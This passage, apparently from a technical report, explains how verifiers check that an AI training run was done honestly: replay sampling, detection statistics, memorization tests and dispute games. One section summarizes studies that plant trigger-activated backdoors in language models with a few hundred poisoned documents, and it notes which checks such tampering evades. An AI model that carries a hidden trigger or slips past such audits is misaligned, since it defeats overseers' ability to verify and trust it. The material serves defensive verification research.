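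In tests on a smaller model, the researchers set the number of checks so that the verifier had at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step. To do this, they used their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real verifier would not have. Compared with random selection, the ranking reduced the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two settings with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the false steps were skipped updates.

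The trainer also supplies the figures behind the ranking. A commitment stops the trainer from changing them later, but they may have been wrong from the start, and the verifier discovers this only by replaying the steps in question. The statistical screen of Nguyen and colleagues failed to recognize fabricated runs for the same reason. With each of three anomaly detectors, a randomly chosen fabricated run looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one at most 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. How well such a screen works can depend on the violation, since one of the detectors recognized runs trained on wrong labels at rates of 98% and 100% on two of the three networks.

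The checkpoints themselves offer a more promising clue, because models tend to overfit the examples they have seen most recently. A checkpoint saved at the end of a segment should therefore do unusually well on that segment's data. In a test by Choi and colleagues, the verifier compares the checkpoint's loss on some of the segment's examples with its loss on validation data, which the trainer did not use for training. The test needs no gradient steps, and it can expose a trainer who secretly left out even a small part of the data. For the Pythia language models, Choi and colleagues used only 10% of the training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes combining such memorization tests at various checkpoints with replays of some segments.

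Memorization gives the verifier some evidence about segments it has not replayed, but only about which data the trainer used. A segment can be invalid for other reasons. Su and colleagues point out that a trainer could use the right data and still change the calculation, for example by making small targeted changes to the updates. They tested the memorization check against an adversary who adapted to it, and it failed in at least one setting, as did the original proof-of-learning check.

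Zhao and colleagues see a general problem with fixed criteria for suspicion, because a trainer who knows the criteria can try to produce a false log that doesn't meet them. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their own protocol, the verifier chooses stages of the training at random. The protocol is meant to make cheating unprofitable for the trainer, which is a more modest aim than finding every false step.

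## What a random sample shows about the steps not checked

A verifier who draws segments at random can calculate how likely the check was to find an invalid one, but cannot prove that every segment is valid. In 2021 Jia and colleagues wrote that a verifier who makes enough random choices can be confident in the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a verifier repeat a state's declared training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The number of draws needed depends mainly on how much of the run is invalid.

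### The chance of missing every invalid segment

Suppose m of a run's N segments are invalid, and the verifier draws n different segments at random. Assume for now that a replay always exposes an invalid segment and never rejects a valid one. The check then misses the problem only if all n draws come from the N − m valid segments. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n segments out of N. All these choices are equally likely, and C(N − m, n) of them contain no invalid segment, so

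P(miss) = C(N − m, n) / C(N, n) ≤ (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

The upper limit comes from considering the draws one at a time. The first lands on a valid segment with probability 1 − m/N. Each valid draw leaves one fewer valid segment, so the next draw is slightly less likely to land on one. Treating every draw like the first therefore slightly overstates the chance of a miss. Zhao and colleagues use the same bound in their proofs.

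The table applies the exact formula to a run of 10,000 segments.

| Invalid segments | Share of the run | Chance that 30 draws find one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 100 | 1% | 26% | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 9,500 |

If only one of a run's N segments is invalid, replaying a random sample of n segments has an n/N chance of finding it, so a verifier needs to replay 95% of the segments for a 95% chance.

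The length of the run hardly affects the chance of detection if the invalid share stays the same. If 10% of segments are invalid, 30 random draws have a 96% chance of finding at least one, whether the run has 10,000 segments or ten million. Sampling can therefore detect large-scale cheating with very little computation. If only 0.1% are invalid, the chance falls to 3%, even though the longer run then contains 10,000 invalid segments and the shorter one contains ten.

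Segment length can greatly affect the chance of catching made-up steps. Suppose a verifier can repeat 1,000 steps of the 78,000-step run from the 2021 experiments, and the trainer made up 7,800 consecutive steps. With one-step segments, the verifier gets 1,000 draws and is practically certain to find a false step. With 100-step segments, it gets ten draws and has about a 65% chance. With segments of a whole epoch, it gets two draws and has a 19% chance. If only one step is false, the chance is between 1.0% and 1.3% in all three cases, because longer segments mean fewer draws but each draw covers more steps.

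### What a clean sample rules out

The verifier doesn't know m, but it can ask which values of m would probably have shown up in the sample. Let s = m/N be the invalid share. If all n replays pass, the verifier looks for the share at which such a clean result would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − s) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small s, ln(1 − s) is close to −s, which gives

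s ≈ 3/n.

If 30 randomly sampled steps all pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than about 10% of all steps are invalid. Lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many replays, so it falls to about 1% with 300 clean draws and 0.1% with 3,000.

"95% confidence" means that if the invalid share were 3/n or more, at most about 5% of random samples would come out clean. It is not the probability that a particular log is valid, which also depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. Suppose the verifier thinks a log is equally likely to be entirely valid or to have 1% invalid segments. With 30 draws, an entirely valid log always gives a clean sample, and a log with 1% invalid segments gives a clean sample 74% of the time. After a clean sample, the probability that the log has invalid segments falls only from 50% to about 43%. If the alternative were 10% invalid segments,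 it would fall to 4%.

Choi and colleagues accept this limit for their own methods. They expect any check that uses much less compute than training to miss a log that misstates only a few data points, and they concentrate on logs that are wrong about a substantial fraction of the data. Whether a share below 3/n can still do serious harm depends on the training and can't be calculated from the sampling formula.

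### Deterring a trainer who wants to save money

A small sample can discourage cheating that it would probably fail to find. Suppose a client pays a trainer twice what the computation costs, and pays nothing if the trainer fails the check. In a run of 1,000 segments, skipping one saves the trainer 0.1% of its costs. If the verifier checks ten segments, skipping one also brings a 1% chance of losing the whole payment, so the expected loss is 20 times the saving.

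Zhao and colleagues built their protocol on this reasoning. In their experiments, the payment was twice the training cost and there was no further penalty. When the verifier checked ten of 1,000 stages, cheating lost money unless the trainer had done at least 90% of the stages honestly. Without competition between trainers, full honesty was the most profitable choice even when the verifier checked a single stage.

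The argument holds only if the trainer's sole reason to cheat is to save on computing. A trainer who gains something else from a false log, for example by hiding what data it used, may accept a small risk of losing the payment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a detailed treatment of such trainers to future work.

### Conditions on the draw

The formula applies only if every set of n segments is equally likely to be drawn, given what the trainer knows when it fixes the log. Fang and colleagues assume that an adversary knows the verifier's tolerance and selection rule. The rule can be public as long as the trainer doesn't know which segments will be drawn until after it has fixed the log.

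The trainer must commit to the whole log before the sample is drawn. Otherwise it could correct only the n chosen segments and pass for any value of m. The commitment must cover everything a replay uses, including the optimizer state and the order of the batches, because a trainer that could choose these later might find a combination that makes the replay match the log.

Committing first achieves little if the trainer can retry without consequences. A log with 10% invalid segments passes a check of 30 draws about 4% of the time, so a trainer who kept submitting such logs would succeed after 24 attempts on average. In the system of Nguyen and colleagues, a scientist whose run fails may post another, but a public ledger records every attempt and its verdict. Anyone who relies on the accepted run can therefore see how many attempts failed before it.

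The draw must also be unpredictable. If the trainer can predict which segments the verifier will choose, it can compute those honestly and falsify the rest, as it could under the rule of checking the largest updates. Zhao and colleagues have the verifier draw the sample using its own secret, independent of the public seed that fixes the order of the training data. Shavit applies the same principle to chips that record snapshots of the weights in their memory. The chips must take these snapshots at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could put different weights in memory at those moments.

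Finally, early results must not reveal which segments will go unchecked. Drawing a fixed number of segments epoch by epoch can reveal this to a trainer who counts the draws. If ten draws are spread at random over a run, the last one falls on average about ten elevenths of the way through, and the trainer then knows that the remaining 9% of the run will not be checked. If the draws had stayed hidden until the end, falsifying 9% of the segments would have been detected about 61% of the time.

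Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, which removes the problem. With 10,000 segments and a 0.3% probability of checking each, the verifier still checks 30 on average, but the number varies. This slightly raises its chance of finding no invalid segments when 10% are invalid, from 4.2% to 5.0%.

A verifier can also divide the run into equal stretches and draw one random segment from each. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) does this for general computing jobs. The customer splits the inputs into i intervals and has a second machine redo the computation for one random input from each. If the contractor cheats on a share c of the inputs, the customer detects it with probability 1 − (1 − c)ⁱ. For c = 10%, 44 intervals are enough for a 99% chance of detection.

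In training, the trainer could commit to one stretch of the run at a time and learn which segment was drawn from it only afterwards. Knowing the earlier draws would not help the trainer avoid detection, because each later stretch would still have its own draw to come. Drawing once from each stretch is also more likely to catch adjacent false segments than drawing from the whole run. Suppose the verifier makes 30 draws and the trainer falsifies a block one thirtieth as long as the run. Drawing from the whole run finds the block 64% of the time. Drawing once from each of 30 equal stretches finds it at least 75% of the time, even if it lies half in one stretch and half in the next, and always finds it if it fills a stretch exactly.

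### When a replay can miss an invalid segment

So far, we have assumed that checking an invalid segment always exposes it. But if the tolerance is above zero, the replay of an invalid segment may still match the log closely enough to pass, so the same formula has to account for both the quality of the replay and the size of the sample.

Let p be the probability that replaying an invalid segment exposes it. A single draw lands on an invalid segment with probability s and then exposes it with probability p, so it finds a problem with probability sp. For n draws,

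P(miss) ≈ (1 − sp)ⁿ.

If 10% of the training steps are fraudulent and the verifier re-runs 30 steps chosen at random, it has a 96% chance of detecting the cheating, provided that re-running a fraudulent step always exposes it. If re-running exposes a fraudulent step only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 79%, and the verifier would have to re-run about twice as many steps to get back to 96%.

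The rule of three changes in the same way. A clean sample of n segments now puts the product sp below about 3/n, so the invalid share s is below about 3/(np). With 30 draws and p = 0.5, the limit on the invalid share is 20% instead of 10%. A verifier who doesn't know p can't state a limit on the invalid share and knows only that few segments of the run would fail a replay.

In the protocol of Zhao and colleagues, p is one half by design, as a result of a measure against lazy verifiers. If trainers are honest, every check passes, so a paid verifier earns the same by reporting success without replaying anything. Once verifiers do that, trainers can cheat safely. The protocol therefore has the trainer hide two types of special stage in the run, computed with a different random seed, and rewards the verifier for each one it finds and reports as the right type. A trainer can pass off a false stage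 as special, and the verifier's report will then match the trainer's claim half the time, so a check catches the false stage only half the time. For 50 checks in a run of 1,000 stages, their bound guarantees a 95% chance of detection only if about 120 stages are false. If p were 1, about 60 would be enough.

Shavit's calculation for chip inspections has the same structure. An inspector checks randomly chosen chips for a snapshot from a forbidden training run. Here s is the share of chips that took part, and p is the chance that a participating chip saved a snapshot during the monitoring period. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a period of 30 days, p is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. In one example, a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year. Detecting the run within 30 days of its end with 90% probability then takes 771 inspections a year.

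Some kinds of cheating make p zero. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a dishonest trainer might submit a program that reproduces the logged weights without really training. Every replay would then match, no matter how many segments the verifier drew, so the verifier has to inspect the code as well.

In ordinary replays, the probability p that replaying a false segment exposes it depends on the tolerance and on how the trainer cheats. A segment that the trainer never computed usually ends far from the replay's result, so p is close to 1. A small change to one update may stay within the tolerance, and then p is close to 0. The trainer chooses which kind of false segment to put in the log, so a value of p measured on one kind may be far too high for another.

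### When honest segments fail

Lowering the tolerance raises p but also makes honest segments fail more often. Sampling worsens this trade-off because each additional draw is another chance for an honest segment to fail.

If each honest segment fails with probability f, and the failures are independent, an honest run fails a check of n segments with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1% and n = 30, this is about 26%. The table gives the same figure for the chance that a perfect replay exposes a run with 1% invalid segments, because the formula is identical. A verifier whose replays wrongly fail 1% of the time therefore has difficulty telling an honest run from one with 1% invalid segments. Checking more segments makes the problem worse, since a check of 300 would reject 95% of honest runs.

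The verifier could allow a few failures. With 300 draws and f = 1%, an honest run has three failures on average and more than seven only about 1% of the time, so the verifier might accept up to seven. A run with 10% invalid segments would have about 33 failures and would almost certainly fail. But a run with 1% invalid segments would have about six failures and would pass roughly three times out of four.

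Repeating a failed segment can help too. If the failure came from noise in the verifier's own replay, a second attempt would probably pass. With f = 1% and independent attempts, both attempts would fail only 0.01% of the time, and a check of 30 segments would reject just 0.3% of honest runs. Repeating the segment doesn't help when the error is in the log itself, for instance from a fault in the trainer's hardware, or when it comes from a fixed difference between two types of GPU.

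Exact matching avoids most of this trade-off. It keeps f close to zero and makes p equal to 1 for any segment whose logged result differs from the replay, so the simple formula applies again.

### Measured pass rates on small networks

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen and colleagues compared the sampling formula with experiments on three kinds of network. The first separates signals from background in particle-physics data. The second is a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs in small images. The third is an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct its input, here handwritten digits. The researchers trained each kind in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 weights, for 25 epochs.

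The experiment produced 2,700 training runs for the verifier to check. The dishonest trainers reversed the sign of some gradient entries, used corrupted training data, or skipped the end of the run and made up the record. Depending on the run, the cheating affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the gradient entries, training examples or steps. The verifier drew ten segments of 50 steps each from every run.

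Reversed signs and corrupted data affected every step, so every segment the verifier drew failed and none of these runs passed. Only the fabricated runs tested the sampling formula, because their earlier segments were computed honestly. The table compares the predicted upper limit, (1 − s)¹⁰, with the share of fabricated runs that passed the replay check. Each measurement covers 45 runs per network type.

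| Fabricated share of the run | Predicted pass rate, at most | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The largest discrepancy is on the convolutional network, where 22 of 45 runs with a 10% fabricated share passed. In 21 of those 22, the draws missed the fabricated part. These runs had only 83 segments, so the exact formula gives a 30% chance of a miss instead of 35%. If the draws were independent, that many misses would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the excess.

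In the remaining run, the verifier did draw a partly fabricated segment, in which the trainer had computed the first 35 of 50 steps and made up the rest. Error was measured relative to how far the weights move during a segment, and a completely fabricated segment had an error of 1 in these experiments. This segment passed because its error was 0.58, below the verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The simple formula assumes p = 1, so it doesn't allow for such a case.

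For the convolutional network, each verifier set its tolerance by replaying segments of its own training run and multiplying the largest error by ten. The tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the verifiers' GPUs did not repeat convolutions exactly, and the largest error differed greatly between runs. At 0.84, the logged weights can be off by most of the distance they moved during the segment, so partly false segments could pass. Even so, the replay check rejected about 3% of the honest convolutional runs, which implies a failure rate of roughly 0.3% per segment at ten draws per run. It rejected no honest runs of the other two types.

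Replaying ten segments took between 0.32 and 1.40 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that replaying 29 segments, enough for a 95% chance of catching a log with 10% of its segments fabricated, would take one to four seconds. The full procedure still took longer than training the network again, because the verifier first trained its own reference model. At the measured speeds, replaying every segment of the trainer's log would have taken about as long as one training run, which is less time than the full procedure took. But the trainer would then have had to keep all its checkpoints, and the verifier would still have needed some honest replays to set the tolerance. Training a reference model is more worthwhile if the verifier can use it for many runs with the same settings.

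### A statistical test on every step

The verifier also used the reference model in a second test, which covered every step of the run. For each step, the trainer recorded 15 or 16 summary figures, such as the loss, the size of the gradient and how far the weights moved. The verifier compared these with the figures from its own run. If such a test could detect false steps, it would provide evidence about the segments that sampling leaves out.

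Its most useful part was a measure called the effective signal. If ḡ is the average of all the entries in the gradient and σ is their standard deviation, the effective signal is

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²).

The denominator equals the average of the squared entries, so reversing signs doesn't change it. Reversing a random share s of the entries shrinks the average to about (1 − 2s)ḡ, and η falls to (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run. That is 64% for s = 10%, 16% for s = 30% and zero for s = 50%. The verifier rejected a run if its average η was below 40% of the verifier's own. As the formula predicts, this test caught every run with 30% or 50% reversed signs. At 10%, it caught 29% of the runs on the convolutional network and none on the other two.

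The other parts of the test contributed very little. A neural network that looked for unusual patterns in the figures rejected almost no runs at the original settings. A check for figures that repeated those of the previous epoch never flagged anything. Nguyen and colleagues then tuned the thresholds for each type of network, aiming to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. The test rejected between 5% and 10% of honest runs on average with verifiers not used for the tuning.

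The statistical test missed the fabricated runs, where it was most needed, because the trainer can make up figures that look like those from an honest run. On two types of network, replaying steps alone worked as well as using both tests together. On the convolutional network, replaying alone did slightly better, because the statistical test added false alarms.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest recomputing the figures during each replay and comparing them with those the trainer reported. This would check the figures against the actual computation, but only in the segments the verifier draws. The chance of catching false figures would therefore follow the same sampling formula as before.

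### Limits of the experiments

The check is weak against a trainer who falsifies only one segment. The verifier drew ten segments from each run, and the runs had between 83 and about 660 segments, so its chance of drawing the falsified one was between 1.5% and 12%. To have the same chance with a longer run, the verifier would have to draw proportionally more segments.

Nguyen and colleagues also simulated the conditions on the draw instead of enforcing them. They chose the segments to check at the start of each run and did not build the public ledger. This does not affect their results, because none of the simulated trainers used the draws, but a real trainer who could see the draws might use them. The experiments used one dataset per type of network and three random seeds per setting, and the largest model had about 500,000 weights.

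The most important limit is that the dishonest trainers followed fixed recipes and did not adapt to the verifier's tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one way of fabricating a run. They did not test logs designed to pass a replay, although earlier research had shown that such logs were possible. Their pass rates therefore support the formula for false segments that a replay nearly always exposes. If a trainer aimed to stay within a tolerance of 0.84, p could be much lower, and the same ten draws would be much weaker evidence about the rest of the run.

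## What a few unchecked steps can change

If every segment in a random sample passes, a verifier can have good reason to believe that at least 90% or 99% of the run's segments are valid. Whether that is enough depends on what the trainer claims about the run. A few invalid segments would leave some claims off by a few percent and make others untrue.

### Minimums and exclusions

Take a log of 1,000 equally long segments from one pass through the data, and suppose that ten of them are false.

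| Claim | What the ten false segments can hide |
|---|---|
| The trainer did at least the logged amount of computing | A shortfall of about 1% |
| The trainer ran training steps on all the listed data | The omission of about 1% of the data |
| The trainer did no more computing than it logged | Any amount of extra computing |
| The trainer used no data outside the list | Any amount of other data |
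| The model has no hidden behaviour | The training that created one |
| The weights descend from the stated starting point | A switch to weights from elsewhere |

The first two claims set a minimum, and the 990 valid segments account for 99% of the logged work and data, whatever happened in the other ten. The remaining claims rule something out, and one false segment is enough to hide it, because the log shows only the weights before and after each segment. A segment logged as 50 steps on public text could have been 50,000 steps on something else.

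Verifiers may need to confirm both that certain training took place and that other training did not. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer might underreport its training to avoid oversight, or overreport it to save money or to skip required data.

A small invalid share can make even a claim about a minimum amount false if the claim concerns a small part of the run. If safety training takes up five of the 1,000 segments, an invalid share of 0.5% could mean that none of it took place. The verifier can easily check this by replaying all five segments, which are identified in the log. It can't target undeclared data in the same way, because that data could be in any segment.

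Claims about the origin of the weights are the easiest for an invalid segment to undermine, because the delivered model descends from the logged starting weights only if every segment in between is valid. Suppose a log contains 499 honest segments of one run, then one false segment that jumps to a checkpoint taken after 4,500 segments of another run, then the last 500 segments of that second run. Of the 1,000 logged segments, 999 are valid. But the delivered model went through 5,000 segments, the log omits most of the data it was trained on, and the first 499 logged segments contributed nothing to it. A clean sample therefore supports the claim that the trainer did most of the logged work, but it doesn't show that this work produced the model.

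### Valid steps on harmful data

A log that accurately records training on harmful examples would pass even if the verifier replayed the whole run. The trainer may not know the examples are there, since language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web. Shavit therefore has the verifier first confirm that the log is genuine, then check whether the data, settings and resulting models comply with the rules.

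In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many harmful documents it takes to give a language model a hidden behaviour. They tried to make models produce gibberish after a certain phrase but otherwise act normally. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times.

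No model reliably learned the behaviour from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The chance that sampling finds a false segment depends on the share of the run that is false, while the hidden behaviour depended mainly on the number of documents. If a trainer adds the same 250 undeclared documents to a run 20 times as long, they affect a much smaller share of it, and the verifier has to replay about 20 times as many segments for the same chance of finding a false one.

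Reading a sample of the logged data would also probably miss the harmful documents. They averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were the same length on average, the largest models were each trained on about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a harmful one, and might not recognize it.

A short stretch of training can also be enough to change a model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and resumed its training with harmful examples added to the data. Within 100 to 300 steps, it learned to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. A hundred steps are about 0.07% of that model's full training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the behaviour, so a false segment near the end of a run probably matters more than one near the start.

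These behaviours were simple, and the researchers did not test whether they persist after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour, in which an AI agent issues a harmful command on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them harmful, and then trained each model further on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With the other trigger and only 2,500 harmful documents, the largest model's rate was 1.4%, in a single run. Hidden behaviours can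 therefore survive clean training, but complex ones may need many more harmful documents than the gibberish did.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), harmful text shifted which of two named options a model preferred. After fine-tuning on clean data, about 40% of the shift remained in a model with 65 million weights, but under 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

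Damage to a model's general quality, by contrast, depends on the share of corrupted tokens, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which finds that the relationship changes with model size and the stage of training. A verifier who cares only about general quality can therefore reasonably focus on what share of the tokens is corrupted.

Someone who inspects every logged example may still misjudge the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples intended to make it answer in German after a trigger. These examples had no effect on their own. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it. In another experiment, clean data raised the rate of harmful answers under a particular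 instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

Whether an example is harmful can depend on the rest of the training data. A verifier who tests the data from each sampled segment separately could find all of it harmless and still be wrong about the run. Clean data that the trainer left out of the log could also matter.

### Limiting how far each segment moves the weights

Jia and colleagues used the size of each update to choose what to replay. The verifier can also set a limit on it, which makes large jumps harder to hide. Suppose it rejects the log unless

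‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ≤ b for every segment i,

where Wᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment i. If m false segments escape replay, their combined movement is the sum of m arrows, each no longer than b. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a path between them, so

‖Σ(Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁)‖ ≤ Σ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ≤ m · b,

where both sums run over the m false segments.

A trainer who wants to hide a large jump must now falsify many segments, so a random sample is much more likely to include one. In the 2021 experiments of Jia and colleagues, independently trained ResNet-20 models were 71.4 apart on average. If b is 1, a trainer would need at least 72 false segments to cover that distance. In a run of 1,000 segments, 30 random draws would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 3% if the trainer made the whole jump in a single segment.

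The limit can't be smaller than the largest movement that honest training produces, which changes with the learning rate. Choi and colleagues therefore compare each segment with its neighbours instead of setting one limit for the whole run, and leave open how large a difference should count as suspicious. The verifier also has to measure the movements itself, because a trainer could make them up.

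The bound limits only how far the weights move within the false segments. An honest segment might have moved them in the opposite direction, so the immediate difference from honest training can be as large as 2b per false segment. Later training can amplify this difference.

A small change in the weights can also have a large effect if it points in the right direction. Let f be one of the model's outputs, such as the score it gives a particular answer. A small change Δ in the weights changes f by about ∇f · Δ, where ∇f is the gradient of f. For a given length of Δ, the effect is greatest when Δ points along the gradient, where it equals ‖∇f‖ · ‖Δ‖. If Δ points in a random direction, the effect is typically smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so to this approximation a random change would typically have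 to be about 84,000 times as long to have the same effect as one along the gradient.

The poisoning experiments suggest that training a hidden behaviour into a model does not require unusually large weight changes. The 100 to 300 steps that changed the Pythia model were ordinary gradient steps, and they probably moved the weights about as far as other stretches of the same length. If so, a check on the size of weight changes would not have flagged them.

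Clarke and colleagues planted behaviours with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that confines the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. With 16 directions, for example, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts the form of the change but not its size, so these results are only indirect evidence about how large the change was. Choi and colleagues list small changes to the weights among the attacks that their method cannot detect.

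### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues developed that method to test claims about data. Proof-of-Training-Data is their name for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Their version checks every segment using little compute and re-runs the suspicious ones, plus a few chosen at random.

To limit the trainer's freedom, the protocol derives the random choices from the data. The trainer hashes each example d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes together with a 32-bit number r of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed:

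s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, and the small circle means joining end to end. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the data and which examples the trainer sets aside for validation. The number r allows the trainer to run several experiments on the same data.

Changing one letter of one example gives a new seed and a completely different order of examples. The trainer must therefore fix the data before it knows the order or the weights, so it can't tailor examples to weights it already has. If the checkpoints fit the resulting order much better than a random one, the trainer very probably used the declared data, though it may also have used other data.

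To test this fit, the verifier relies on overfitting to recent examples. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation data − loss on d.

The verifier calculates how much this score rose during the segment:

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

For most examples from that segment, the rise should be above the median for the training data as a whole. If the declared order were wrong, about half would be above it. In that case, 65 or more out of 100 examples would exceed the median only about 0.2% of the time.

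The same scores give an upper estimate of how much data the trainer left out. Omitted examples should have ΔM scores like those of validation data. Suppose 10% of the validation examples fall below some value of ΔM, but only 4% of the segment's examples do. If the trainer had omitted a share λ of the segment, those examples alone would put about 10% × λ of the segment below that value, so λ can be at most about 40%. The estimate assumes that the trainer chose the omitted examples at random.

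Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. In GPT-2, average memorization of a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then gradually faded. The pattern was visible in 1% of the data, and sometimes in 0.1%. Testing 1% takes about 1.3% as much computing as the training run, because the verifier calculates four sets of losses and each loss takes about a third as much computing as a gradient.

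The method exposed several simulated deceptions. When a log switched from one run to another, the weights changed abruptly, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data before the switch. When the researchers spread the change over several segments, the validation loss looked normal but the memorization peaks were missing. The method could also distinguish a complete segment from one with as little as 5% of its data left out.

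The memorization check did not reveal added data, even when one segment had 50% more, because the verifier doesn't know which extra examples to test. The size check did catch that addition, since the weights moved further in that segment than in its neighbours. The weights also moved further when the researchers added only 5% more data from a different source. But a modest addition in a few segments would escape both checks. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted hidden behaviours. The method is better at showing that a trainer used the listed data than at showing that the trainer used no other data.

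Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always overfit recent data. In the original experiments, the effect weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. The scores for correct and incorrect segments then overlapped closely in the smallest Pythia model, but the effect remained clear in the model with 1 billion weights. Choi and colleagues tested only language models and expect that image models, which often see the same data many times, may need a different test. Their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where the trainer does not know the data in advance and so can't derive a seed from it.

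Later research shows that memorization can be delayed. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses a language model could reproduce during training. Late in training, the model memorized addresses after a delay at an average rate of 3%, compared with 1% right after seeing them. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, cites a finding that attempts to identify individual texts from the Pythia models' training data barely beat guessing.

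Both results make it doubtful that testing for memorization could show whether a trainer used one particular document. They don't refute Choi and colleagues' test, which averages over many examples soon after the model has trained on them.

Liu and Sharma compared the test with their own replay system and confirmed that memorization cannot reliably detect added data. By replaying 1% of steps, their system detected added, omitted and substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. However, they spread the tampering evenly over the run, which gave the system many chances to find it. If only one step were false, the system would replay it only 1% of the time.

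## Replacing the sample with a second full run or a cryptographic proof

If only one step among thousands is false, a random sample will probably miss it. A verifier who must rule out even one false step therefore needs a method that covers the whole run. Another party can repeat all the training, the trainer can supply a cryptographic proof for every step, or protected hardware can certify which program ran.

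### Searching for the first disagreement

Srivastava and colleagues adapt the verification game, which Teutsch and Reitwießner designed in 2019 to settle disputes about computations on blockchains. A client who doubts a model asks an auditor to repeat the training from the beginning. The auditor needs enough computing power for a full run, but the referee who settles the dispute needs very little.

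1. The trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals during training and combines the hashes in a hash tree.
2. The auditor trains with the same data, settings and random seeds, and builds its own tree.
3. They compare the roots of the two trees. If the roots match, so do all the checkpoints, and the audit ends.
4. If the roots differ, they compare the hashes one level down, each of which covers half of the run. They continue in the first half if its hashes differ, and otherwise in the second. They repeat this until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree.
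5. The referee starts from the last checkpoint on which they agree, recomputes the next step and sees whose hash is right.

With a hash for each of 78,000 steps, the search takes 17 rounds, because 78,000 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). A trainer who refuses to send a hash in time fails the audit. The auditor has to support any accusation of cheating by showing the step where it happened.

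In the earlier example of a model with one weight, the trainer's false log was 0, 5, 2, 6, 8. An honest auditor gets 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75, 9.375. They agree after step 1 and disagree after step 2, so the referee computes step 2 from 5, gets 7.5 and rules against the trainer. The auditor carries its own weights forward instead of starting each replay from the log, so every comparison after the false step also shows a mismatch.

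If an auditor repeats the full training run and gets the same final weights as the delivered ones, the declared data and settings are enough to produce the model. This rules out undeclared training data that changed the model. A verifier who replays only 99% of the segments can't rule that out.

### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

In Verde, designed by Arun and colleagues, a client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee, who can be the client, settles the dispute in two phases. Verde is meant for cases where even one step of a large model may be too much for the referee, who would have to load a checkpoint of many gigabytes to run it.

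The first phase finds the disputed step. Hashing a large model after every step is slow, so each trainer saves only N checkpoints during the run. After the referee has found the first one that differs, the trainers repeat just the stretch before it, again with N checkpoints, and so on down to a single step. The repeated work is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

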